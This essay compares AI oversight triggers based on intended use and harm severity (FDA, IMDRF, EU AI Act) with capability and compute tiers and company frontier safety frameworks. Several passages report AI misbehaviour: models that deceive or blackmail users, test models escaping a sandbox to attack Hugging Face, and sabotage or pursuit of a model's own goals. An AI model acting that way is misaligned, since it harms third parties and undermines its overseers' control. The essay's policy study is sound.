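# Should AI Oversight Follow Capability, or Intended Use and Severity of Harm?

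## What an oversight trigger is, and the two kinds on offer

An oversight trigger is the fact about an AI system, or about the company that makes it, that makes a legal duty apply. Every AI safety law needs one, since few people want a spam filter to go through the same checks as a program that reads cancer scans. One kind of trigger is based on intended use, meaning what the maker says the product is for, and severity of harm, meaning how bad the result would be if the product failed. Medical device regulators have worked this way for decades. The other kind is based on capability, meaning what a system can do, whatever its maker sells it for. Lawmakers turned to capability once companies began selling AI models that could write code or discuss a rash without having been built for either task.

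### Trigger and duty

An oversight trigger determines who a law covers, and a duty is what the law requires them to do. Two American bills, neither of which became law, had very different triggers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to developers of models that took a very large amount of computation to train. It would have required them to write safety plans explaining how they would test for catastrophic harms and reduce the risk of such harms. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have applied to companies that developed, distributed or used AI for decisions affecting people's access to jobs or to services such as banking and health care. It would have required them to write risk management plans and impact assessments.

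*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses the California bill as its standard case of a model-based law and the Texas bill as that of a use-based law. The two bills would have required similar paperwork, but California's would have required it from a handful of AI laboratories, and Texas's from any larger company that used software to sort its job applications.

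So a person can favor either trigger whether they want strict duties or light ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a third option, a trigger based on the developer, using something like a company's annual research spending, and they say it would work with a range of more or less stringent requirements. Most of the dispute is about who the law should cover.

Triggers and duties are not fully separate, because a trigger limits which duties make sense and when. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that developers generally cannot measure a model's capabilities until they have trained it. A lawmaker who wants a duty to apply before training therefore needs some other trigger. Similarly, a duty to prove that a product works for its intended use means little if the maker has not stated one.

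Both triggers are proxies for risk, which the EU's AI Act defines as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Nobody can measure that combination directly in a new AI system, so lawmakers pick a proxy they can check. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no objection to this in itself, since the law uses proxies all the time. Intended use represents the situations in which people will rely on the product, while capability represents everything people could do with it, including things nobody advertised. Intended use fails as a proxy when users depart from what the maker said, and capability fails when a model could do great harm but nobody is in a position to use it that way.

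### Intended use at work: medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the longest experience with the first kind of trigger. It sorts devices into about 1,700 generic types and puts each type in one of three classes. According to FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*, the class depends on the intended use, the more specific "indications for use", and the risk to the patient or user. In the agency's example, a scalpel's intended use is to cut tissue, and a label that adds "for making incisions in the cornea" gives it a narrower indication. A salesperson can also convey an indication to a buyer orally.

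Even before the FDA assigns a product a class, intended use helps determine whether the agency can regulate it at all. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA has authority only over software that meets the legal definition of a device, and that Congress has excluded several kinds of software from that definition based on their purpose. These include software for hospital administration and software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease.

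| Class | Risk | Example | Controls | Usual route to market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Lowest | Elastic bandage | General | Most types need no review before sale |
| II | Moderate | Mercury thermometer | General and special | 510(k) clearance, or De Novo if the device is new in kind |
| III | Highest | Pacemaker | General, plus premarket approval | Premarket approval |

General controls are the baseline for every device. They require the maker to register its facilities, list its products, follow good manufacturing practice, label the device properly and report adverse events. Special controls are extra requirements for a particular type of device, such as a performance standard. A class III device usually sustains life, goes inside the body, or may pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

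Three routes to market matter here, and FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* sets out what each demands:

- **510(k) clearance.** The maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an older device already legally on sale. The comparison covers intended use, technological characteristics and, where needed, performance tests. Most class II devices take this route, along with some in class I.
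- **De Novo classification.** A device with no predicate falls into class III by default, however mild its risks. Under De Novo the maker asks the FDA to put it in class I or II instead, and must show that general controls, with or without special ones, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. If the FDA agrees, the device founds a new type, and FDA training slides add that it can then serve as a predicate for other companies' products.
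- **Premarket approval.** The maker of a class III device must supply valid scientific evidence, including clinical evidence, that the device itself is safe and effective for its intended use. This is the most demanding of the three.

An applicant for premarket approval has to prove something about its own device, while an applicant for 510(k) clearance has to prove that its device is like somebody else's older one. How much assurance 510(k) clearance gives therefore depends a good deal on the older device.

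About 1,450 AI-enabled devices have gone through this system since 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service, most of them in class II and most with 510(k) clearance. These are largely narrow tools in fields such as radiology and cardiology, and their purpose is fairly clear. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device built on generative AI, which produces free text or images. It had given one such product, a patient-facing application from RecovryAI, a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up development and review but does not allow the product to be sold.

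### Capability tiers, general-purpose models and FLOP

A capability tier is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards or duties under a law or company policy. Some tiers concern a specific dangerous skill. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, covered models that performed at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons or automating the discovery of software flaws. Other tiers compare a model's general capabilities with those of other models. The EU's tier for "high-impact capabilities" covers any model that matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models.

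Such tiers are needed because of general-purpose models. The AI Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, describe a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. This definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". By contrast, the same article defines a system's intended purpose, the EU's term for intended use, as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

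A model is a trained network, and an AI system is a model plus an interface through which someone can use it. One model can be part of hundreds of systems, each from a different company, and much of the dispute over triggers is about whether regulators should look at the model or the system.

Capability is hard to measure, so lawmakers often count computation instead. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one step of arithmetic on the kind of number computers use for fractions and very large values. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, compares computation to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. A FLOP count for a model is the total for its whole training, closer to the miles on a car's odometer than to its speed. (Writers often use "FLOPs" or "FLOPS" for operations per second as well, which causes confusion.)

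Training consists of showing a model a great many examples and adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. The total therefore grows roughly in proportion to a product:

training computation ∝ number of parameters × amount of training data

A developer who doubles both the number of parameters and the amount of training data uses about four times as much compute. The European Commission takes 10^23 FLOP as typical for training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. It also treats that figure as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that a model is general-purpose, provided the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues note in their review of legal definitions of AI that, in its examples, the Commission does not count a model as general-purpose if it only generates music or only transcribes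 speech, even when its training compute exceeded that figure.

A FLOP count measures how much computation went into training a model, not what the resulting model can do. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes computation as a proxy for capabilities, which are in turn a proxy for risk. The count is practical to use because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an inspector can check it.

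### Both triggers in one law

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses both kinds of trigger. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

The double structure is partly a result of timing. Lenhart and colleagues recount that the Commission's 2021 proposal was based on intended purpose. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, negotiators had to fit products with many shifting uses into a scheme built for products with narrow uses. The Parliament wanted public disclosures from the makers of all such models, while the governments in the Council preferred a code of conduct. The final text followed the Commission's idea of tiers, with heavier duties for the most capable models.

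On the intended-use side, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways for a system to become high-risk. A system qualifies if it is a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of such a product. It also qualifies if its use appears on a list in the EU's AI Act. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and arrange for human oversight, among other duties. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an EU amendment that took effect in July, postponed these duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products.

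The capability-based duties began in August 2025. Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of systemic-risk models must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, a model is classed as systemic-risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above a set amount of training computation, or if the Commission decides it qualifies. The duty to report incidents closely resembles device makers' duty to report adverse events to the FDA, but its trigger is different.

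### One model, three cases

Suppose a company trains a large language model and sells it as a general assistant. A second company builds the same model, unchanged, into a product that reads patients' test results and suggests a diagnosis. Testers then discover that the same model can find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them.

| Case | Trigger: intended use and severity | Trigger: capability |
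|---|---|---|
| General assistant | No medical claim, so no device in the US; in the EU it depends on how the maker describes the product | Covered if the model reaches the tier |
| Diagnostic product | Covered, because a wrong diagnosis can injure a patient | Same answer as for the assistant; the medical use changes nothing |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Not covered, because nobody sells the model for this | Covered if the tier includes this skill, or if the model is among the most advanced |

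The first trigger works best for the diagnostic product. Most AI medical devices in the EU need an outside assessment, which automatically makes them high-risk, and the AI Act's duties apply on top of device law, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The duties fall on the second company, which chose the medical use and knows something about the patients. A capability trigger would add nothing here, and it could miss a worse product, because a weaker model might misread the test results more often and still fall below the tier.

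The positions reverse in the case of the software flaws. A criminal who uses the assistant to break into a company's network is misusing it, and the AI Act defines misuse as use outside the intended purpose. The harm could be severe, but it would not come from a declared use. Biden's order would have fitted this case closely, and it applied even to models whose developers had added safeguards against such use. The case is plausible. Sexton reported in May 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were limiting access to their latest models to selected organizations because the models were so effective at cyber offense and defense.

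A general assistant is hard to classify by intended purpose. In non-binding draft guidelines, the European Commission proposes to treat a system as high-risk if its maker presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the rest of the marketing contradicted it. On that reading, the assistant could come under the high-risk rules even if nobody sold it for a high-risk purpose, which stretches the idea of an intended purpose quite far.

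### Where the two sides part

Supporters of the two triggers disagree on five points:

1. How easily a maker can game a device's class before sale, for instance through its choice of predicate or the wording of its claims.
2. Whether a stated use still describes the product a few years after approval, or whether the maker's claims drift without new review.
3. Whether a general-purpose assistant has an intended use at all, or only a maker's list of things it would rather customers did not do.
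4. Whether anyone can measure capability well enough to hang a legal duty on the result, given that developers may have reasons to score low.
5. Which trigger would catch a dangerous general-purpose system, and whether it would do so before the harm or after.

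## The case for following intended use and severity of harm

Supporters of use-based rules argue that governments have usually regulated what people do with a technology rather than the technology itself. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, gives the example of a hammer. Someone who attacks another person with a hammer is liable for the attack, but no legislature has written a separate code for hammer makers. Perault's closer comparison is the internet. American lawmakers did not regulate the protocols that carry web pages and email, but people who used them to commit fraud were still guilty of fraud.

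Perault works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and would benefit from lighter rules on developers. Others without that interest reach a similar conclusion. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published an essay titled "Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use". In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) want regulators to look at where people will use a system and whether its training data suit that setting. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) recommend that regulators choose their targets by what a system does and its consequences, and use its technical properties only as a last resort.

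These writers propose quite different duties. Perault mainly wants prosecutors to enforce existing laws after someone has caused harm. Frazier and Reddie suggest ratings, like the age ratings on video games, which either the industry or a government institute could run. Medical device regulators go much further and keep riskier products off the market until the maker has produced evidence. Their approach is the strictest version of the idea and has the longest record.

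### How the FDA classifies a device

Suppose a company has written software that analyzes head CT scans and alerts a specialist when a scan may show a stroke. The company has to answer four questions.

1. **Is it a device?** Besides the exclusions for hospital administration and healthy lifestyles, Congress excluded electronic patient records and software that only stores or displays certain data. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also excluded some software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for the advice. The stroke software cannot use that last exclusion, because Congress kept software that analyzes medical images under the FDA's authority.
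2. **What is its intended use?** The company might say that the software moves urgent scans to the front of the line, or that it diagnoses stroke. These are different intended uses, even if the code is identical.
3. **What class follows?** The product takes the class of whichever existing device type fits it. No type fitted when Viz.AI brought software of this kind to the FDA, so the company used De Novo, and in 2018 the FDA created a class II type for it. The type covers software that alerts clinicians to urgent scans while the ordinary reading of scans carries on in parallel.
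4. **What evidence does the company owe?** Viz.AI had to meet the De Novo standard for its stated use. A later company with a similar product can name Viz.AI's as its predicate and seek 510(k) clearance.

None of these answers depends on how much computation went into the software or what else the underlying model might be able to do.

### The international grid for medical software

The three American classes cover everything from bandages to pacemakers. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, has a finer scheme for software alone. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) sets out four levels for software that has a medical purpose of its own and is not part of a hardware device. IMDRF offered the scheme as a common vocabulary and left each country's legal classes in place.

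A product's level depends on two facts about its intended use. One is the state of the patient:

- **Critical.** Accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. The patients may be fragile, and the user may have little time to reflect on what the software reports.
- **Serious.** Accuracy matters a great deal, for example to avoid an unnecessary biopsy, but treatment is not normally a race against time. The user has some chance to notice a mistake.
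- **Non-serious.** The condition changes slowly and predictably, and needs only minor treatment.

The other fact is what people will do with the output. Software can treat or diagnose, so someone will act on its output immediately or soon. It can drive care by helping with a diagnosis or treatment, sorting patients by urgency, or detecting early signs of disease. Or it can merely inform care by listing options or gathering information that will not prompt action soon.

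| State of the patient | Treat or diagnose | Drive care | Inform care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Stroke software can fall into several levels. An acute stroke is a critical condition, so the top row applies. IMDRF's example of level IV is software that analyzes brain images to determine whether a stroke was caused by a blockage or by bleeding, so that doctors can choose a treatment. A mistake could kill the patient, because a drug that dissolves clots can make bleeding worse. Software that only sorts scans by urgency drives care, which makes it level III. IMDRF assigns level II to software that estimates a person's risk of developing stroke or heart disease so that doctors can plan prevention.

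The level IV and level III products could contain the same image-analysis network. They differ in what the maker tells doctors to do with the result. IMDRF goes by the "objective intent" shown in the maker's documents, so a private intention does not count.

Other rules limit what a maker can do with the wording of the intended use. A product for several conditions takes the highest level that any of them would give it. A serious condition counts as critical if patients will use the software without professional help. A maker who changes the statement of intended use must work out the level again.

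The level doesn't measure the software's quality. A careless product and an excellent one with the same stated use get the same level, and the difference should become apparent later, when the maker has to produce evidence. IMDRF also left the software's technology and transparency out of the calculation, though it told makers to consider both when managing risk. Its follow-up document, IMDRF (2025), gives more attention to hazards that come from a device's design as well as from its intended use.

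### The EU's high-risk route

Article 6 of the EU's AI Act, which contains the two routes to high-risk status, extends the same approach well beyond medicine.

According to the European Commission, the route for regulated products covers products under the EU product-safety laws in Annex I. These laws include medical device law, so the stroke software would normally qualify through this route.

The other route uses Annex III, which lists particular uses in eight areas:

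- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications. A provider can sometimes exempt its system under Article 6(3) on the ground that it poses no significant risk.

Lawmakers judged severity in advance when they wrote these lists, so products are not scored one by one, as they are under the IMDRF grid. This approach is also cruder, because a tool that ranks applicants for a warehouse job and one that helps assess asylum claims are both classed as high-risk, with largely the same duties.

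Those duties fall mainly on the provider. Besides managing risks, keeping documentation and arranging for human oversight, it must check the quality of the training data and make sure the system records events automatically and is suitably accurate and secure. It must also give clear instructions to the organization using the system. The provider must complete a conformity assessment before sale, which it carries out itself for most Annex III uses. It must then monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents. The organization using the system also has duties, including following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee it.

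None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus moved both dates:

| High-risk system | Original date | Date after the 2026 Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Products under Annex I laws | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of the delayed duties had been due to start. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the delay was meant to give policymakers time to produce standards, tools and guidelines. The Commission had first proposed that the duties could start earlier if this material was ready, but the final law has fixed dates, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so the use-based duties will start more than two years after them, even though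 their trigger is older and more familiar. Under a use-based law, someone still has to decide what adequate accuracy or oversight means for each use, and that takes time.

### "Harm arises in use"

Frazier and Reddie compare a Ford F-150, a large pickup truck, with a small Fiat. The truck is heavier and more powerful, but an experienced driver taking it down a narrow street at 10 miles an hour is much safer than a teenager driving the Fiat at 90. Speed limits apply to both vehicles. The analogy favors their side a little, since governments also regulate how companies build cars.

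In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more detailed argument in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* that most defenses against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in email scanners. A phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link, may read exactly like a normal message about a deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model writing the email has no access to. To rule out phishing, a developer would have to stop the model from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

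Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that blanket statements either way do not help. Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection is harder to accommodate. If a model learns during training to deceive people, it will carry that tendency into every product built on it, and customers will generally be unable to detect it. A model might even blackmail or defraud its own user, and then it makes little sense to put the duty on the user.

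MacCarthy and Beier (2026) describe in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* how, in the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a sandbox, a closed environment for experiments, and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI had not released the models, so there was no customer and no labelled product. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. They still want to identify specific risks and deal with each one, and to make AI companies liable for what their agents do.

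A supporter of use-based rules can answer that running a hacking test is itself a use of the model, and that the law could regulate it as one. MacCarthy and Beier's own proposal, official oversight of a process for writing AI research protocols, is similar. But this differs considerably from medical device regulation. Device law does cover trials of unapproved products on patients, but by that stage the maker has decided what the product is for. The developer of the models that attacked Hugging Face was still finding out what they could do.

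### "A defined task can be tested"

This is probably the best argument for the medical approach. Wang and colleagues explain that the developer of a task-specific system can set aside some data during training and use them later as a test. For the stroke software, these would be scans for which doctors already know the answer. Testers run the software on them and calculate two figures:

sensitivity = strokes flagged ÷ all scans that show a stroke

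specificity = scans correctly left unflagged ÷ all scans without a stroke

If 100 of the scans show a stroke and the software flags 90 of them, its sensitivity is 90%. A regulator can then ask whether missing one stroke in ten is acceptable when a specialist will look at every scan. It might well not be if nobody else will look. Knowing the intended use lets testers decide what to measure and gives the regulator some basis for judging the result.

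Wang and colleagues attribute this to three features of a defined task: the target is obvious, the inputs are limited, and another team can repeat the test. A general-purpose model lacks all three, so testers try to measure broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that barely resemble people's actual work. A different prompt or more training can also change the model's behavior considerably. A commentary in Fortune (2026) adds that a regulator relying on capability tests would have to anticipate every harmful task and setting, as well as tools that did not exist at the time of the test.

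Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that lawmakers who regulate by use also have to predict which uses of a very flexible technology will be dangerous. Jeremie Harris made the same point to a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca. Harris said that nobody can count all the uses of a system like ChatGPT, and that regulating it use by use would be a losing game of whac-a-mole.

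Supporters of use-based oversight usually argue that lawmakers need to list only the decisions that can badly hurt someone, and that most of these are familiar, such as hiring, lending and medical treatment. If a bank starts using a chatbot to judge loan applications, the rules on lending already apply. This approach works well when the user is an organization in a regulated field, but much less well when an individual uses a model at home to do something nobody had thought of.

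Test results for a well-defined task may not apply in a new setting. Frazier and Reddie describe a company that uses a model trained mostly on English-language medical literature from North American hospitals to analyze records from rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa. The model's test results in North America would reveal little about its performance in those clinics. They want developers to disclose the source and age of the training data, so that a rating for one setting would not automatically carry over to another. A statement of intended use helps here only if it names the patients and places as well as the task.

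### "The burden matches the stakes"

Under a use-based rule, a company faces expensive checks only if its product could do serious harm. Perault worries about startups, which cannot assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance as large companies can. Frazier and Reddie worry more that rules will target the wrong systems. A computation threshold could cover a large climate model that poses little danger and miss a small system that a hospital relies on.

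Technical triggers can also push companies toward a different technique with the same risks. Wang and colleagues give the example of EU law on genetically modified crops, which targeted recombinant DNA technology, a way of directly combining pieces of genetic material. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations, and obtained commercially useful crops that may be just as risky or riskier. A rule based on a crop's effects would have given them less reason to switch.

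However, use-based rules can be very burdensome, as Ball and Ramakrishnan show with Texas's HB 1709. The bill's definition of a "decision" covered anything that could materially affect someone's access to a job or service. An employer might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a vacancy on social media, because the platform's algorithm would determine who saw the advertisement, or to draft the job description with a chatbot's help. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example involves a small business, which they note the bill exempted, but the point holds for larger businesses. They expect some companies would have avoided AI altogether.

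The IMDRF grid suggests a way to fix this. It separates software that makes a diagnosis from software that only supplies information, even when the patient has the same disease. The Texas bill covered employment without a similar distinction between rejecting an applicant and helping to write a job advertisement. With one, the drafters could have limited the strict duties to software that effectively decides who gets the job. So the Texas example counts against loosely drafted use-based rules more than against use-based rules in general.

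### "Publishing a model may be protected speech"

In the United States, opponents of model licensing can also invoke the First Amendment's protection of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require the government's permission to publish. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require a mathematician to get a license before publishing the source code of an encryption program. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before any new ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

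If publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, is speech, courts could strike down a law that requires a license to release them. They are less likely to strike down a rule about using AI to diagnose patients or screen job applicants, because it regulates conduct.

Courts may well refuse to extend the argument to weights. Programmers exchange ideas by reading and writing source code, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Even protected code can be regulated to some extent. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because of what the program did. Many capability-based duties would not prevent publication anyway. A law can require a developer to test a model for dangerous skills, or to protect it from theft, without requiring a license to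 publish.

Use-based rules have a free-speech problem too. Regulators infer intended use largely from what the maker says, so a company can argue that the regulators are penalizing its speech. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), an appeals court overturned the conviction of a salesman on free-speech grounds after he had promoted a drug for a use the FDA had not approved. The free-speech argument is therefore a good reason to avoid publication licenses, but a weak reason to prefer intended use to capability in general.

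### "Copied weights are hard to police"

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and the developer cannot recall them. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2024) quotes, argues that a model's creator cannot prevent every harmful use, just as the maker of a web browser or calculator cannot. Wang and colleagues add that people can easily move a model between countries with different laws. Regulators can, however, locate a hospital that uses the model and revoke its license.

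The difficulty of recalling a model can equally support the opposite conclusion, because if a published model cannot be withdrawn, the time just before publication may be the only chance to stop a dangerous one. Use-based rules are also hard to enforce on copies. Someone who privately runs a downloaded model for a criminal purpose has no label for a regulator to read and will not carry out an impact assessment. IMDRF noted in 2014 that copies of medical software often spread beyond the manufacturer's control.

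Supporters reply that most serious crimes require more than an AI model. Wang and colleagues trace the steps to a biological weapon, from an idea to a genetic sequence, then to a live organism that someone must grow, test and spread. The later steps require materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Governments can screen orders for biological materials and license the researchers who handle them, whichever model the criminal used. They would also have to check whether AI makes any of those barriers easier to get around.

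This reply is weaker for hacking, where the attacker may need only a computer and an internet connection. Kapoor and Narayanan now treat cyberattacks as an urgent risk because AI agents can carry them out autonomously. Defenders can still protect some places, such as the networks under attack, but hacking has no equivalent of the laboratory supplier who can refuse an order.

Some supporters of use-based rules accept that such cases may need another approach. Frazier and Reddie would let large amounts of computation trigger a closer look at a model's training data and intended uses. Wang and colleagues would allow rules based on technical properties under three conditions: a rule based on use would be impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms. They think the possibility of catastrophic harm, including AI-assisted biological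 weapons and loss of control over advanced systems, can justify acting before anyone has used a model.

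## The case for following capability

Supporters of capability-based rules consider it normal to act before anyone has used a model. In *Explaining frontier model*, Rijo (2026) traces the term "frontier AI" in policy to a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and co-authors. They applied it to models that might have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". That definition does not include what the developer sells the model for.

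### General ability and dangerous ability

Some capability scales rank how able a system is overall. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind sorted systems by comparing them with people. A "competent" system does at least as well as half of skilled adults, an "expert" one at least as well as 90% of them, and a "superhuman" one better than everyone. They rated narrow and general systems separately, and put ChatGPT at "emerging", the first level for general systems. The paper is now mainly of historical interest, since the models it rated are long out of date. In June 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published a more detailed set of nine scales, each running from one to five, for abilities such as language, vision and social interaction.

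These scales may help people plan schools or forecast jobs, but they make poor triggers for a legal duty. Morris and colleagues put the chess program Stockfish on their top level for narrow systems, though it is no threat to anybody. The levels are also no guide to what a regulator should require. For example, it is not obvious what a company should do differently once its system reaches level four in social interaction.

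A dangerous-capability threshold describes a specific way a model could help cause severe harm. To set one, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then defines the threshold as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to follow one of them. Knowing the path also helps the developer choose safeguards. If the danger is that a criminal gets help making a nerve agent, the developer should block requests for that help and prevent thieves from copying the model's weights. Lawmakers can attach a legal duty to a threshold like this because the developer knows roughly what to test for and what to do if the model reaches it.

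A general measure can still serve the more modest purpose of deciding who must run the dangerous-capability tests. The EU uses its "high-impact capabilities" category in this way. Rijo quotes another general definition, from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, under which a frontier model is one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Under a relative definition like this, an unchanged model drops out of the category as the field advances, even though a model that could help make a nerve agent in 2026 will still be able to in 2028.

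### How the companies' tiers work

AI companies had dangerous-capability tiers before any law required them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies. The three below are the best known.

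Google's threshold for weapons, "CBRN uplift level 1", covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model reaches it by giving people with low or medium resources enough help to increase the expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google describes roughly these steps:

1. Before the first release outside the company, testers run "early warning evaluations". They try to give the model suitable tools and extra computation, since an attacker might do the same.
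2. Google compares the results with an alert threshold. This is meant to warn that the model could reach the critical level before the next full assessment.
3. If the model passes the alert threshold, Google judges how close it is to the critical level, with help from outside experts where needed.
4. If the model has reached the critical level, Google writes a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must accept the argument before release.

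Google also recommends "Security Level 2+" for the weights of such a model. That level adds measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response to a standard from the think tank RAND. The April 2026 revision, version 3.1, introduced lower "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe.

OpenAI sets two capability levels for each kind of danger. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability could open unprecedented new routes. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

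In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet the threshold. The stricter controls had started more than three weeks before OpenAI was confident that Astra had the capability. A precautionary tier ought to work like this, though it takes a lot of extra computation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the computation being monitored.

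Anthropic has revised its tiers most often. The change log for its Responsible Scaling Policy lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). A model reaches the policy's threshold for AI research if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Version 3.1 clarified that AI capabilities as a whole would have to advance twice as fast, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not count.

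No single test determines whether a model has reached that point. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the equivalent threshold in its policy at the time, but admitted that such judgments were becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. If a model crossed the threshold, the policy required Anthropic to show in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0, which relies on published safety goals and on Risk Reports that cover all of Anthropic's deployed models.

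In the first version, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In version 3.1, the company clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it.

All three companies write their own thresholds and judge the results, whereas a medical device maker cannot redraw the boundary between class II and class III when its product nears it. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the latest revision but objects that the framework still depends on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. Another, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that the 2025 revision did not yet specify what OpenAI would do about a Critical model.

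Competition adds to the problem. When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little danger. If every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. Google writes that its safeguards will protect society only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection. This is a good reason to put the tiers into law.

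### The laws

The EU AI Act bases its systemic-risk category on Article 3(64), which compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Rijo notes that the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

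The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, its benchmark results and how many people use it. Because the number of users is not a capability, lawmakers evidently wanted to be able to cover a moderately capable model that much of Europe relies on.

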